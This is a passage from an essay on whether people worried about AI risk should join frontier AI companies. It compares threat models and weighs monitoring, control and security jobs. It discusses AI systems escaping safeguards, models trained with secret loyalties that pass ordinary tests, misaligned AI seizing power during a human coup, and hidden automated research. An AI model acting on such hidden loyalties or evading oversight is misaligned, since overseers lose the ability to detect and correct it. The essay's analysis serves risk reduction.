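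His first point is right about the field as a whole, but one person can't use it to decide which side needs her more. His second point is strongest where it concerns evidence. A legislator deciding whether to halt development would want to know what the most advanced systems do, and results that a developer published against its own commercial interest would be hard to dismiss. The part about regulation depends on a company supporting rules that would cost it money, and Carlsmith himself is wary of plans that rely on Anthropic doing good things at a significant cost to its business. That leaves a fairly narrow role inside a company, which is to produce and publish evidence of danger. An employee in most other posts would do less for restraint than she could outside.

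Restraint may fail too, because states may never agree to it, or may agree and cheat. 80,000 Hours also raises the possibility that slowing research while the supply of chips keeps growing would make later progress faster and more dangerous, because developers would have far more computing power when they sped up again. A halt on training that didn't limit the supply of chips could have this effect.

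Another way to respond to a race is to help the most careful company win. 80,000 Hours thinks this could reduce risk if one developer really is unusually responsible. But a large lead for one company also makes the next threat worse.

### Seizure of power by a few people

So far, the developer's leaders may have been careless or under pressure, but they haven't been the attackers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, consider what happens if they are. The report describes three routes:

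- Political or military leaders replace people with AI systems that are loyal to them alone.
- Leaders of an AI project build systems with secret loyalties, which pass ordinary tests but serve those leaders when it matters.
- A few people keep the strongest capabilities, such as hacking and strategic planning, to themselves, and use them to gain power until nobody can stop them.

Past coups needed many helpers, who could refuse. Hadshar (2025) argues in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for 80,000 Hours, that AI could remove this obstacle by letting a small group seize power with an AI workforce and no human help. Employees of a frontier developer could lose their power to obstruct in the same way. If it takes five engineers to train a secret loyalty into a model, any of them can refuse or report it, but if an executive can have an AI system do the work, perhaps none of them will hear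 about it. An employee's refusal therefore matters less as AI systems take over the research and the company needs her less.

Detection may last longer. An auditor can sometimes expose a secret loyalty just by giving a model many different tasks and studying its behavior. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* suggests that such audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in today's models, but that this could change as models get better at hiding things. It also raises the possibility that defenders will win only if the company has recorded all of its training data. An outsider can't create that record later, so building it early is a good specific reason to take a job at the company.

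The people the employee is guarding against may be her managers. Hadshar points out that power-seeking people in authority might remove a safeguard when it becomes inconvenient. A record gives little protection from a chief executive who can delete it. The employee can build the record, but somebody outside the company should hold a copy and have the right to inspect it. Hadshar also notes that if the outsider is a government, more oversight may make it harder for company leaders to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

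Under this threat, an ordinary alignment job can also do harm. A researcher who makes models more obedient, without also making them refuse illegal orders, gives the plotters better tools. Some alignment work avoids this problem. Hadshar says alignment audits help against both human power grabs and AI takeover, because they make it harder for people or AIs to tamper with a system's aims.

A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argued that a human coup attempt would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves, since the plotters would have to trust the AI with the takeover and couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check. This is plausible, and it gives someone worried mainly about misalignment some reason to care about coups too.

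Few people can work on this risk full time. Hadshar knows of only a few dozen people working on it at all, and she advises most others to keep it in mind but not work on it directly for now, because clumsy efforts could start a scramble for power or give ambitious people ideas. An employee in almost any technical job can follow that advice by asking who will control what she is building.

### Gradual loss of human influence

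People could also lose control through a series of ordinary purchases, without a coup or an AI takeover. Firms replace workers with AI systems because the systems are cheaper. Officials let AI draft decisions, and later let it make them. This could happen even if every system did exactly what its buyer asked for.

Hadshar explains how the steps could combine, though her main subject is power passing to a small group. Governments have an economic reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work, pay taxes and are less likely to rebel. That reason would disappear if AI companies paid most of the taxes, and strikes would have no force if machines did the work. Hadshar thinks the same dynamics could take influence away from all humans.

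Tax law, public spending and rules on which decisions officials may delegate all affect this threat, and frontier developers control none of them. A company that refused to sell labour-saving systems would probably lose the customers to a competitor. So the argument for working at a frontier company mostly fails here, and researchers worried about this threat should look first for jobs in governments, universities or political organisations.

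A few tasks remain for staff inside the companies. Many people may come to rely on AI advice about politics, and Hadshar worries that the advice could favor the companies that built the models. Staff can change how a model is trained to give advice, although outsiders can test the released version for bias. Staff can also measure which decisions customers are handing over to AI and publish the figures, so that a government sees the change while voters can still influence it.

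It is unclear how to prevent gradual disempowerment. 80,000 Hours lists the problem as an emerging priority, while it counts power-seeking AI and extreme power concentration among its core problems. Someone who joins a government ministry to work on gradual disempowerment may spend her first years working out what the ministry should do about it.

The seven cases compare as follows:

| Threat | Point of action | Best-placed employer | Main doubt |
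|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned systems used before release | Access, monitoring and shutdown on the company's servers | Frontier developer | Very capable systems may evade every restriction |
| Theft of model weights | Servers, employees and suppliers | Frontier developer | Rivals may need only the insights |
| Misuse by customers | Safeguards and release decisions, then defences in the wider world | Frontier developer for the safeguards, government or nonprofit for the defences | Other models may lack the safeguards |
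| Alignment that arrives too late | The time available, and new methods | Advocacy group or independent research group | Nobody knows how hard alignment is |
| Competition that is too fast | Laws, treaties and ways to verify them | Government, think tank or verification group | States may refuse or cheat |
| Seizure of power by a few people | Training records, audits and access rules | Frontier developer, with an independent auditor outside | Leaders may remove the checks |
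| Gradual loss of human influence | Taxes, public institutions and limits on delegation | Government | Nobody has a tested remedy |

### One offer under two threats

Suppose a frontier developer offers a security researcher a job rebuilding the access system for its strongest internal model. The new system would cut the number of employees who can use the model from 800 to twelve, all of them senior. Everything in this example is made up, and her estimates account for whoever the company would hire if she declined.

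If theft is the threat that matters, this is an excellent job. It reduces the number of people a thief could bribe or hack from 800 to twelve. Only an employee can do the work, and the company will adopt what she builds because it asked for it. She estimates that she would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.006 percentage points.

If the threat is a seizure of power by the company's leaders, the same system gives twelve people exclusive use of the strongest model and removes 788 possible witnesses. She estimates that she would add 0.004 percentage points of risk, and doing the job better would add more. She should accept the offer in the first case and decline it in the second.

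The guess that security helps at any company, responsible or not, does not hold when the threat is concentration of power, which Chaver lists among the risks that better security may increase. The effect depends on whom the security restrains. Protection against outside thieves can leave a dishonest executive with more power, while a rule that nobody can change a training run alone restrains the executive too.

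She could ask the company to change the job. The twelve would keep their access, but the system would record every use, and an auditor they couldn't dismiss would read the records. The auditor's connection would give a thief one more way in, so she expects the changed job to reduce the risk from theft by 0.005 points, a little less than the original job would. It would reduce the risk from a seizure of power by 0.001 points.

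### Choosing without knowing which threat is real

The researcher probably isn't certain about either threat. Let *p* be the chance that theft is the one that matters, and 1 − *p* the chance that it is a seizure of power. She also has an offer from a nonprofit that develops audits for secret loyalties. That job would do nothing against theft and would remove 0.003 points of risk from a seizure of power. The expected gain of each option, in thousandths of a percentage point, is the gain under each threat times its probability:

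- original company job: 6*p* − 4(1 − *p*)
- changed company job: 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*)
- nonprofit job: 3(1 − *p*)

| Chance that theft is the threat (*p*) | Original company job | Changed company job | Nonprofit job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −3.0 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 5.0 | 4.6 | 0.3 |

The nonprofit job is best if *p* is below about 29%, the original company job is best if *p* is above about 83%, and the changed job is best in between. That middle range is wide, which is why people who are unsure about threats often favor tasks that help against several of them. She only has to decide whether she is nearly certain which threat is real.

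People in information security make this case for their own field. Chaver thinks it makes sense to choose a problem based on which attacker one fears most, whether rogue AI, a hostile state or terrorists, but adds that much of the work will help against all three. The skills also transfer, so someone whose problem proves hopeless can switch to another fairly easily. In 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), Tantum Collins describes information security as a rare AI issue that everyone agrees on. That agreement is encouraging, but everyone might also agree to the twelve-person access system if nobody raised the risk of a coup.

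A task that helps against every threat may help only slightly with each. If the researcher attributes a fifth of the total risk to one threat, a task that works only against that threat has to be five times as effective to match one that works equally well against every threat. Some narrow tasks could be that effective. A reliable way to verify a halt in AI development might do nothing to prevent a coup and still be worth more than a general improvement in office security.

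She also doesn't need to spread her career across threats for the sake of balance, because other people are working on them and what matters is the total risk that remains. If her best estimate clearly favors a narrow task, she should take it. She should be more hesitant to take a task that does harm under a threat she finds plausible, because a mistake about *p* could make her work worse than doing nothing.

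Asking for the changed job may also give her evidence about *p*. Suppose she starts at 50%, and the company refuses to let anyone outside the twelve read the records. It could have innocent reasons, such as cost and secrecy. But if she thinks leaders who want power for themselves are twice as likely to refuse as leaders who don't, *p* falls to one third. The expected gain would then be −0.7 for the original job and 2.0 for the nonprofit job, so she should go to the nonprofit.

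## How the answer changes with the company's willingness to act

A company that won't let an outsider read its access records may also ignore most of what its safety researchers build. That would lower *a*, the chance that the company adopts the work, in the formula for the gain from a job. But such a company probably has few safety researchers, so one more could make a bigger difference there than at a company that has a hundred. The researcher needs to estimate which effect is larger.

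### Four levels of caution

In January 2025 Buck Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, described four situations in which safety staff might find themselves. In *Ten people on the inside*, he ordered them roughly from the most cautious developer to the least:

- The developer makes a safety case, a documented argument that its systems pose very little risk. Shlegeris's rough standard is a chance below 1% that its AI systems escape in their first year of deployment, and below 5% if they try fairly hard to get around the safeguards.
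- The developer is reasonable but in a huge rush, so it can't implement safeguards carefully or err on the side of caution.
- The developer is rushed and unreasonable. It is bad at implementing safeguards and doesn't want to put much effort into them.
- The developer is in an existential war, with a hostile country or with AI systems, and would mind defeat as much as an AI takeover.

Shlegeris thinks competition will probably keep developers from holding themselves to the safety-case standard.

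The effect of an extra safety researcher depends on the developer's situation. A developer that insists on a safety case will hold a model back until the safeguards are good enough, so her work may mostly bring the release forward. A reasonable but rushed developer will release the model on about the same date with or without her, so her work makes the model safer at release. An unreasonable developer will also release on schedule, but it may not use her work. In a war, she could probably get a safeguard adopted only if it didn't reduce the chance of winning.

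### Ten worried employees

Shlegeris works out in detail a scenario in which ten people at a rushed and unreasonable developer are very concerned about a catastrophe from misalignment. The company sometimes talks about AI risk but doesn't take misalignment very seriously, perhaps least of all the danger of a model that schemes against its developers.

The ten have some freedom because the company, like many startups, is a "do-ocracy", where people who want something done can mostly go ahead and do it. But they have little political capital, and they keep their jobs only as long as the company finds it easier to leave them alone than to fire them. So anything they introduce has to meet two conditions:

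- It has to be cheap. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten with 3% of the company's computing power.
- It has to cause colleagues very little trouble. If a safeguard makes somebody else's work harder, the company will get rid of it.

They can still build something as complicated as they like, provided that nobody outside the team has to deal with the complications.

Within these limits, Shlegeris thinks the ten could try the same kinds of work as a large safety team. They could gather evidence of the danger to make the company more willing to act, put safeguards in place, and do alignment research to try to produce a model they could trust with further work. He concludes that "Ten is much better than zero", and that ten really thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk from their company. In the comments, he says he usually advises people against leaving a company with very few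 safety staff, though his advice depends on the person's skills and he makes an exception for Anthropic, which has many safety staff.

The ten's priorities should depend on the company's rivals. If several companies are equally advanced and only some are careless, Shlegeris would have the ten focus on safety at their own company and leave published research to people elsewhere. If the careless company is clearly ahead, more responsible companies should perhaps prioritize research that the leader can adopt over the safety of their own products. In both cases, he expects far more concerned people outside the company than inside it, and wants the outsiders to produce work that the ten can use.

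This scenario about ten such people is hypothetical. Shlegeris says it motivates much of Redwood's research, which looks for safeguards that a company can run on a small budget. That research would be valuable if he is right, but it doesn't test whether a reluctant company would let anyone install those safeguards.

### What the ten could get done

Several commenters on the post thought Shlegeris was too optimistic. One disagreement was about computing power. A commenter said he had talked Shlegeris into the 3% figure. This was probably Ryan Greenblatt, Shlegeris's colleague at Redwood, whom the post credits with helping to develop its ideas. He started at 1% because the company might have about a thousand researchers, then raised the figure because the company would have its own reasons to approve some of the team's projects, such as monitoring how staff use models or training a model to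 give forecasts and advice.

A commenter called Rohin also began with 1%. He is almost certainly Rohin Shah, who heads the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety and Alignment team at Google DeepMind. He argued that teams developing new capabilities use more computing power than the ten would, and that the company would gain less from the ten than from its other researchers. He therefore lowered the figure to perhaps 0.3%, or 1% for an especially well-chosen group. Another commenter, Zac, thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its own safety team before going back on that promise.

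The estimates differ by a factor of ten, but the decision to join doesn't depend much on which is right. If a company hypothetically spent $10 billion a year on computing, 0.3% would still be $30 million, or $3 million for each of the ten. Shah said that useful safety work is possible on 0.3%.

He objected mainly to the condition about colleagues, writing that "approximately zero useful things" leave everybody else's work undisturbed. Zac agreed, saying that people in a hurried company get something barely working and move on, so anyone who wants to change it has to offer a benefit that makes up for the risk of breaking it.

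Shah explained this more fully in an interview with Wiblin, recorded in December 2025. Google DeepMind has to produce a single set of weights for its model Gemini that satisfies perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as following instructions, running fast, speaking many languages and being safe. A change meant to improve one can unexpectedly disrupt others. He said the company does care, but can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time. He recommends treating companies as apathetic, not hostile, which means telling them exactly what to do and why it won't damage anything else they want. If he is right, a researcher can't conclude that her employer is indifferent to the risk just because it doesn't use her work.

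Shlegeris evidently replied in the comments that he was thinking mostly of models the company uses internally, and that Google's systems are more complicated than most. Shah then conceded one exception, a monitor that reviews records of internal activity after the fact. Unlike the monitor in the earlier hypothetical job, it wouldn't delay each action, but it couldn't block any either. Shah expected even this to cause some trouble, but not too much, especially if the team also used the records to produce analyses the company wanted.

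He also told Wiblin that filters outside a model are much easier to change than its weights. So the ten could probably find some measures their colleagues would tolerate. But few of those measures would change how the company trains its models, and a reluctant company is least likely to give them a say in training.

The two sides came closer to agreeing about political skill. Shah agreed with Zac that a well-selected group might achieve something but that ten safety researchers picked at random probably wouldn't achieve much. The reply conceded that at least some of the ten would need "serious hustle and political savvy", which it called atypical but not absent among AI safety people. This weakens the original claim quite a lot, because ten people who write good papers but dislike arguing with managers may not be much better than none.

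The last objection was that secrecy might shut the ten out. One commenter gave three ways this could happen:

- The company could stop information from passing between teams. The ten couldn't audit risky work themselves and would have to get somebody on each team to do it.
- Managers could decide that people worried about misalignment always cause trouble, and stop hiring them.
- AI systems could do so much of the research that a small trusted group carried on the main project without telling anyone else.

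Shah replied that the first of these can happen without anyone planning it. He said that information flows badly by default in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people. He would bet that most employees of Anthropic and OpenAI would agree, though he said he might be relying too much on his experience at Google. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, some employees of AI companies likewise say they have little more access to models than academics do. A job offer from a frontier developer is therefore weak evidence of inside access unless it specifies which systems the new employee may see.

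A secret project is more speculative, but it would be more damaging. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* describes how a company might arrange one by replacing many of its capabilities researchers, especially junior ones, with AI systems and moving the people to other teams to avoid a suspicious wave of departures. The AI workers couldn't leave, and the company could watch everything they did and erase their memories. If this is realistic, the ten could be useful for years and still know nothing about the most dangerous system. Someone who expects AI to automate AI research soon should count only the years before her employer could do without her.

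### Greenblatt's five plans

Greenblatt later applied the same idea to governments as well as companies. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, October 2025) describes five futures, ordered by how much political will there is to reduce the risk, and estimates the chance that misaligned AI takes over in each.

| Plan | Who acts | What happens | Takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, under a strong agreement | About ten years of heavy investment in safety while AI advances slowly | 7% |
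| B | The US government | It secures a lead of one to three years for safety work | Between A and D |
| C | A leading company | It spends a lead of two to nine months on misalignment | Between A and D |
| D | A small team inside a company | It works on safety with limited computing power and almost no support | About 45% |
| E | Almost nobody | There is hardly any dedicated effort | 75% |

These figures are second-hand. The 7% and 75% come from an AI-generated abstract of Greenblatt's post, and the 45% comes from *the current bottleneck is political will not research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay calls its figures tentative and describes Plan D as roughly today's world, with maybe ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place.

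According to the abstract, Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into improving Plans C and D, and that company staff and leaders are critical to both. Under Plan C, the company hurries to get AI systems to the point where they can take over safety work, even if its methods are rough. Under Plan D, the team tries to get as much research as possible from the company's models and to prepare for that handover with far less help. Under Plan E, there is so little to work with that the priority is to create political will.

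Greenblatt's risk figures for Plan E and Plan D differ by 30 percentage points. If four developers each had a safety team of ten, and those forty people accounted for the whole difference, each person would remove 0.75 points of risk. That is 250 times the researcher's first estimate for the monitoring job, which was 0.003. But Greenblatt's figures compare different scenarios, and don't measure the effect of adding ten people to the same company. A company that tolerates a safety team is probably more careful in other ways too, which would account for some of the 30 points. Nobody knows how much, so 0.75 points is better read as an upper bound than as an estimate.

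*the current bottleneck is political will not research* draws a different lesson from the same numbers. It points out that the risk falls from 45% under Plan D to 7% under Plan A, mostly because of political will. The essay argues that companies don't adopt even basic, well-known practices while they are competing, so somebody has to force them to. A reader who agrees might decline the company job and campaign for enforcement.

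To compare the two conclusions, suppose that four developers account for equal shares of the 45%, so that *R* is about 11%. With the earlier guesses for a company that will probably ignore the work (*s* = 1%, *a* = 3%, *d* = 50%), the monitoring job removes about 0.0017 percentage points. A campaigner would match that by shifting a probability of about 1 in 22,000 from Plan D to Plan A. That sounds easy for a skilled campaigner if governments are close to an agreement, but very hard otherwise. Greenblatt's emphasis on company staff makes most sense to somebody who thinks Plan A can't be achieved.

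An employee might also try to move her own company from Plan D to Plan C by persuading its leaders to use a lead over competitors to improve safety. A post on Greenblatt's shortform page expresses doubt that ordinary employees can do much about high-stakes decisions by pressuring the leadership, but accepts that evidence could change the minds of Anthropic's leaders. If so, a researcher who produces a convincing experiment has a better chance of persuading them than one who argues in meetings.

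### What a willing company can do for the others

Holden Karnofsky's account of how employees can help starts from a company that already wants to act. He gave it in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2025. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, now works there too, and he told listeners that he was "not exactly a neutral party". He thinks a competitive frontier company can reduce risk in three ways:

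- It can develop safety measures that are cheap and practical enough for a company to use without falling behind. Other companies are then more likely to copy them, and may feel pressure to do so.
- It can gain a reputation for responsibility that helps it recruit. Competitors who want the same people then have a reason to become more responsible, and they may invent safety measures of their own.
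- It can tell the world how powerful models behave in tests and in ordinary use, whatever its competitors do.

Karnofsky compares the first of these to a campaign for farm animals. Advocates funded by his former employer, Coefficient Giving, asked companies one at a time to promise to buy only cage-free eggs. A few protesters were often enough, because companies disliked the bad publicity and the promise cost them little. But someone first had to work out a standard that was cheap for companies and still helped the hens. He guesses that companies have kept about half of their promises, maybe more, so counting every promise as adoption would overstate the campaign's success.

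How much a safety measure slows a company's progress matters most when the company is unwilling to act. Suppose there are three safety measures, each of which removes a separate part of a company's risk and slows its progress somewhat.

| Measure | Progress lost | Share of the company's risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.1% | 5% |
| Medium | 1% | 10% |
| Heavy | 10% | 40% |

A company willing to give up 12% of its progress adopts all three measures and removes 55% of its risk. A company willing to give up only 0.2% adopts the light measure and removes 5%. Suppose a researcher reduces the progress a company must give up for the medium measure to 0.1%. The more willing company keeps a little more progress but is no safer unless it uses that gain for other safety measures. The less willing company can now adopt the medium measure as well, and removes 15% of its risk. So the researcher's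 work may do the most good at a company she doesn't work for.

The example assumes that companies choose the measures that give the most safety for their cost. In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026), Shlegeris warns that developers don't always choose this way. For example, an unwilling company might reject the light measure because one manager dislikes it, but keep a more expensive one because it impresses customers. A researcher who wants other companies to copy her work needs to know who will decide and what they care about, as well as what the work costs.

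Karnofsky's other two ways depend more on the company where the researcher works. A careless company can't use a reputation for responsibility to recruit, so a talented person who joins it slightly weakens the incentive for other companies to become responsible. It may also refuse to publish evidence against its products. One commenter on *Ten people on the inside* worried that a very irresponsible developer would block such research or keep the results secret, but added that it might also distrust research done elsewhere. If both are true, evidence from inside might still persuade the company's managers, even though the public would never see it.

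### One more person at an unwilling company

Suppose the researcher can choose between two companies that pose equal risk. One has a hundred safety staff and adopts 40% of their work, and the other has ten. Suppose also that the value of an extra person's work is inversely proportional to the number of staff already there, so hers would be worth ten times as much at the small team if both companies adopted the same share of it. The small team is then the better choice if its company adopts more than 4% of its work. At 8% she does twice as much good there as at the large team, and at 2% half as much.

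This rule fails for very small teams. It implies that the first safety researcher at a company is worth the most, but she would have nobody to share the work with or back her up in an argument. Karnofsky predicts that anyone who joins a company with no one working on safety will have a terrible time. The most valuable person to add may therefore be the third or the sixth.

Karnofsky also doubts that we can ignore who would otherwise fill the job. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that when a company loses all its safety people, it tends to move capabilities researchers into their jobs, because it wants at least someone doing good safety work. If the researcher takes one of those jobs, she may only free a colleague to return to building more capable models. That would make *d* smaller than the size of the team suggests, though still fairly large if the colleague understood the company's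 systems but had little interest in misalignment.

His impression is that people who chose a company because it needed them more have been more disappointed than people who chose one where they would thrive. He would send only one or two in ten of the most sought-after safety researchers to the less responsible companies. The disappointment matters because miserable researchers do worse work and leave sooner. But the evidence for it is the impression of someone whose company benefits from the advice, and people can feel they failed even if they slightly reduced the risk at a company where nobody else would have.

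Adoption also depends on the person, which the 4% figure doesn't account for. Shah told Wiblin that his team knows what it needs to do and now needs people who will get the obvious thing working more than people who want to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. If that is true at Google DeepMind, it is probably even more so at a company that cares less about safety. An engineer who takes a cheap measure from another company and installs it without annoying anyone might get 20% of her work adopted, while an inventive theorist might get 1%. On the numbers above, the engineer should join the small team and the theorist should join the large one.

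A company's willingness to act can change while she works there. Karnofsky thinks a dramatic shift in political will is most likely to come from new scientific evidence or an incident that makes the risk concrete. Suppose the unwilling company normally adopts 2% of the small team's work but would adopt 50% after a frightening incident, and there is a 20% chance of such an incident while she is there. The expected adoption rate is then 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 50% = 11.6%, well above the break-even point of 4%. This probably overstates the benefit, because the company could also hire fifty more safety staff after an incident, though they would need months to learn the systems she already knew.

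The company's reluctance also affects how much she could achieve at the nonprofit. If she builds a cheap monitor there, a reluctant company will use it only if someone inside is willing to install it and defend it when colleagues complain. If ten such people already work at the company, she can leave that to them and do her research outside. If there are none, the company is less likely to use any outside group's work, and she may do more good by joining the company to install other people's inventions than by adding one of her own.

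## The general argument for having concerned people inside, and the case against it

The general argument for joining a frontier AI company doesn't require an employee to do any safety work, not even installing measures that other people developed. It covers an engineer who makes training runs cheaper, a recruiter or an accountant, as long as they worry about catastrophic risk. People who make this argument point to several possible effects, some much more plausible than others.

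### Five ways presence might help

A concerned employee with no safety task could still make a company safer in at least five ways:

- She fills a post that a less concerned person would otherwise have filled.
- She changes her colleagues' opinions.
- She objects to a bad decision, first to her manager and perhaps later to a regulator or the press.
- She acts together with colleagues, for example by threatening to resign.
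- She is already there when the company faces a decision that nobody foresaw.

Filling the post achieves nothing by itself. If a worried engineer writes the same code as an unworried one would and never mentions her worries, the company is no different for having hired her. So the first effect depends on the other four, or on her doing harmful work less eagerly than her replacement would have.

A 2024 comment on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk, combines most of these effects and goes much further than 80,000 Hours does. The commenter thinks that today's companies may well build superintelligence whether or not people worried about safety take part, and that if such a person turns down a job, someone less skilled and less motivated by safety gets it. The commenter also thinks beliefs within an organisation converge over time, so a few persuasive people who keep warning of disaster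 can change what the whole organisation believes.

The commenter extends the argument to jobs building more capable models, and thinks it is "probably net-positive to take capabilities jobs at major orgs". Someone else would do the work about as well, the commenter argues, but by taking the job you are "filling a slot with safety-minded beliefs". The commenter also suggests two reasons why a capabilities job could be better than a safety job at the same company. Safety staff may not know about everything the company is developing, so capabilities staff have more chances to raise the alarm. Managers can also dismiss a warning more easily when it comes from someone whose whole job is safety than when it comes from an engineer who builds the models.

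The first reason fits Shah's account of how badly information flows inside large companies. The second is also plausible, but it depends on worried engineers being unusual, because managers at a company where half the engineers warn about extinction will have heard the warning before.

Both reasons depend largely on somebody speaking up. Another participant in the discussion wasn't aware of any researcher who had blown the whistle on their own lab. The commenter replied that current systems weren't dangerous enough yet, and that people would give up their jobs when someone was risking the entire human race. An engineer who joins on this basis is relying on a prediction that she will have the courage to speak up, possibly years from now.

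### George and the chemical weapons laboratory

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a man facing a similar choice. George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes them. The older man replies that the laboratory will exist either way, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a contemporary without such scruples, who would push the research along with more zeal. He admits that he is offering to help partly because this other candidate alarms him.

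Williams used the case to argue against utilitarianism, which judges actions by how much happiness results. A utilitarian compares the results of George accepting and refusing, and concludes that he should obviously accept. Williams traced this conclusion to "negative responsibility", the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do themselves. On that view, it hardly matters that the other chemist, not George, would be doing the zealous research.

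Williams thought this answer was wrong for George. A person's actions come from commitments he has built his life around, and utilitarianism requires George to drop one because of what another man plans to do. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, but he didn't think integrity always outweighs the consequences. In a second case, a captain is about to have twenty prisoners shot, and offers to free nineteen of them if a visitor called Jim kills the other one. Williams supposed the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should kill the prisoner, but thought the decision should be much harder than utilitarianism makes it.

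*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) gives a version of the replaceability argument that could answer George. In this version, we subtract what the next applicant would have done from both the harm and the good that someone does by taking a job. An engineer who joins an oil company adds little or nothing to its emissions, because someone else would have done the job. But if she gives much of her salary to good causes and the other engineer wouldn't have, nearly all the good her donations do is due to her.

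The argument in the LessWrong comment has the same structure, with concern about AI in place of donations. It works only if the engineer would speed the company up about as much as the next hire but is much more worried about AI. At a company that attracts many worried applicants, the next hire may be just as worried as she is, in which case her presence adds nothing.

MacAskill grants Williams's point about George but argues that many people aren't in George's position. Some have no deep commitment against the work. Others have one that rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner, for example, might hate oil companies because they damage the climate, without noticing that a job at one could help her reduce the damage. He argues that integrity then requires her to revise the commitment. His real-life example is Friedrich Engels, who hated his job at a capitalist firm but kept it to pay for Karl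 Marx's research.

Whether this helps a researcher who is uneasy about a frontier developer depends on what she is committed to. If she is committed to preventing a catastrophe, and avoids these companies only because she thinks they make one more likely, she is like the climate campaigner. Integrity gives her no reason to stay out if joining would reduce the risk. But her commitment may be that she herself won't build something that could kill everyone. Then she is like George, and it doesn't matter to her how good the next applicant is. 80,000 Hours takes this second view seriously, and says there is a strong common-sense moral case against doing harmful work even if somebody else would do it anyway.

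### How replaceable the engineer is

The factual part of the replaceability argument has also lost support. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours retracts its earlier emphasis on replaceability. It advises anyone who wants to rely on the argument to analyze the job in much more detail, and says that a person who suits a job well probably isn't especially replaceable in it. A candidate can also ask the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire her.

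The 80,000 Hours review applies this to AI companies. A company that offers someone a job probably expects her to do it better than the next candidate. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that these companies are short of talent, so one more good engineer means more work gets done. Whether that is good or bad depends on whether the work reduces risk.

An anonymous adviser quoted in the review argued that the harm is small anyway. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person increases the field by about 1/6,000. The adviser thought this harm was likely to be much smaller than the benefits of having a concerned person who could learn from other fields and influence norms and decisions. But if the engineer joins a team of 200 that trains one of the world's strongest models, her share of that team's work is 1/200, which is thirty times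 larger. 80,000 Hours is wary of the adviser's kind of reasoning because people can use it to justify unethical actions, though it doesn't say the reasoning is never right.

Someone who takes a capabilities job on general grounds also can't easily reduce the harm by working with less zeal, as George would have. MacAskill praises Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews, partly for deliberately running them less efficiently than another manager would have. For an AI engineer, doing the same would be dishonest, and it would weaken her influence, since 80,000 Hours points out that criticism is far more powerful when it comes from a high performer. So she has to be good at her job if she wants people to listen, but the better she is, the more she speeds up the company.

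Joe Rogero always answers "No" when software engineers ask him whether to work at a frontier lab. He says he wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on "my not being too good at my job".

### Why one more worried employee may change nothing

Rogero's main objection is that a person who joins a lab today has no real chance of delaying superhuman AI from there. The most reckless company sets the pace, so slowing a careful one may not slow the field. He says that many safety-focused people left OpenAI, and that those who stayed have to use their professional standing sparingly to keep their positions.

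This claim is only about newcomers and slowing AI down. A newcomer who fails to delay a model might still get a dangerous feature removed before release. But the general argument is that having concerned people inside makes decisions of every kind safer, and many worried people care most about the decision to slow down.

Rogero also doubts that a newcomer would be well placed to raise the alarm. The company will probably keep its most sensitive information for senior people, some of whom already say privately that they would blow the whistle. A whistleblower usually gets only one chance, because afterwards the company will move her away from anything sensitive even if the law stops it from firing her. There may also be no moment when the danger becomes obvious to outsiders, so she may wait for better evidence until it is too late, or speak early and find that nobody understands why she is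 alarmed.

A junior employee doesn't choose the company's strategy, and even its leaders have limited room to change it. 80,000 Hours expects the same commercial pressure to push all the frontier developers towards similar behavior, whatever their staff believe. Concerned people have helped lead these companies from the start. Shane Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, and former OpenAI safety researchers founded Anthropic as a more cautious alternative. They had far more authority than a new engineer would, and they still ended up competing with one another.

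Anthropic's current staff provide a more direct test. In September 2026 Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Fortune, 2026). He said companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

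Anthropic's leaders are worried about AI, yet the company still builds it, so concern alone is not enough to stop a company. The general argument can still hold, because a worried company may build more carefully than an unworried one. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Jacob Coxon, whose resignation prompted these remarks, said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared that it would. But a company whose leaders are already worried gains less from another worried engineer.

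Marks's remark also complicates the common objection that companies promote people who fit in. If he is right, promotion at Anthropic doesn't remove people who are afraid of AI, but it may still favor those among them who think the company should carry on. 80,000 Hours tells applicants that most staff who praise a company's impact are honest but are a selected group who believe in its decisions. A worried person who thinks the company should stop is less likely to apply and more likely to leave, and one who stays may change her mind. The number of worried employees is therefore weak evidence of how many would resist a particular decision.

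### No test and no reason to leave

The engineer who joined on general grounds also has trouble learning from experience whether her presence helps. If the company delays a risky model, she can credit people like her, and if it releases the model, she can tell herself that the release would have been worse without them. She stays either way, and she might be right both times, but she would reach the same conclusion if she had no influence.

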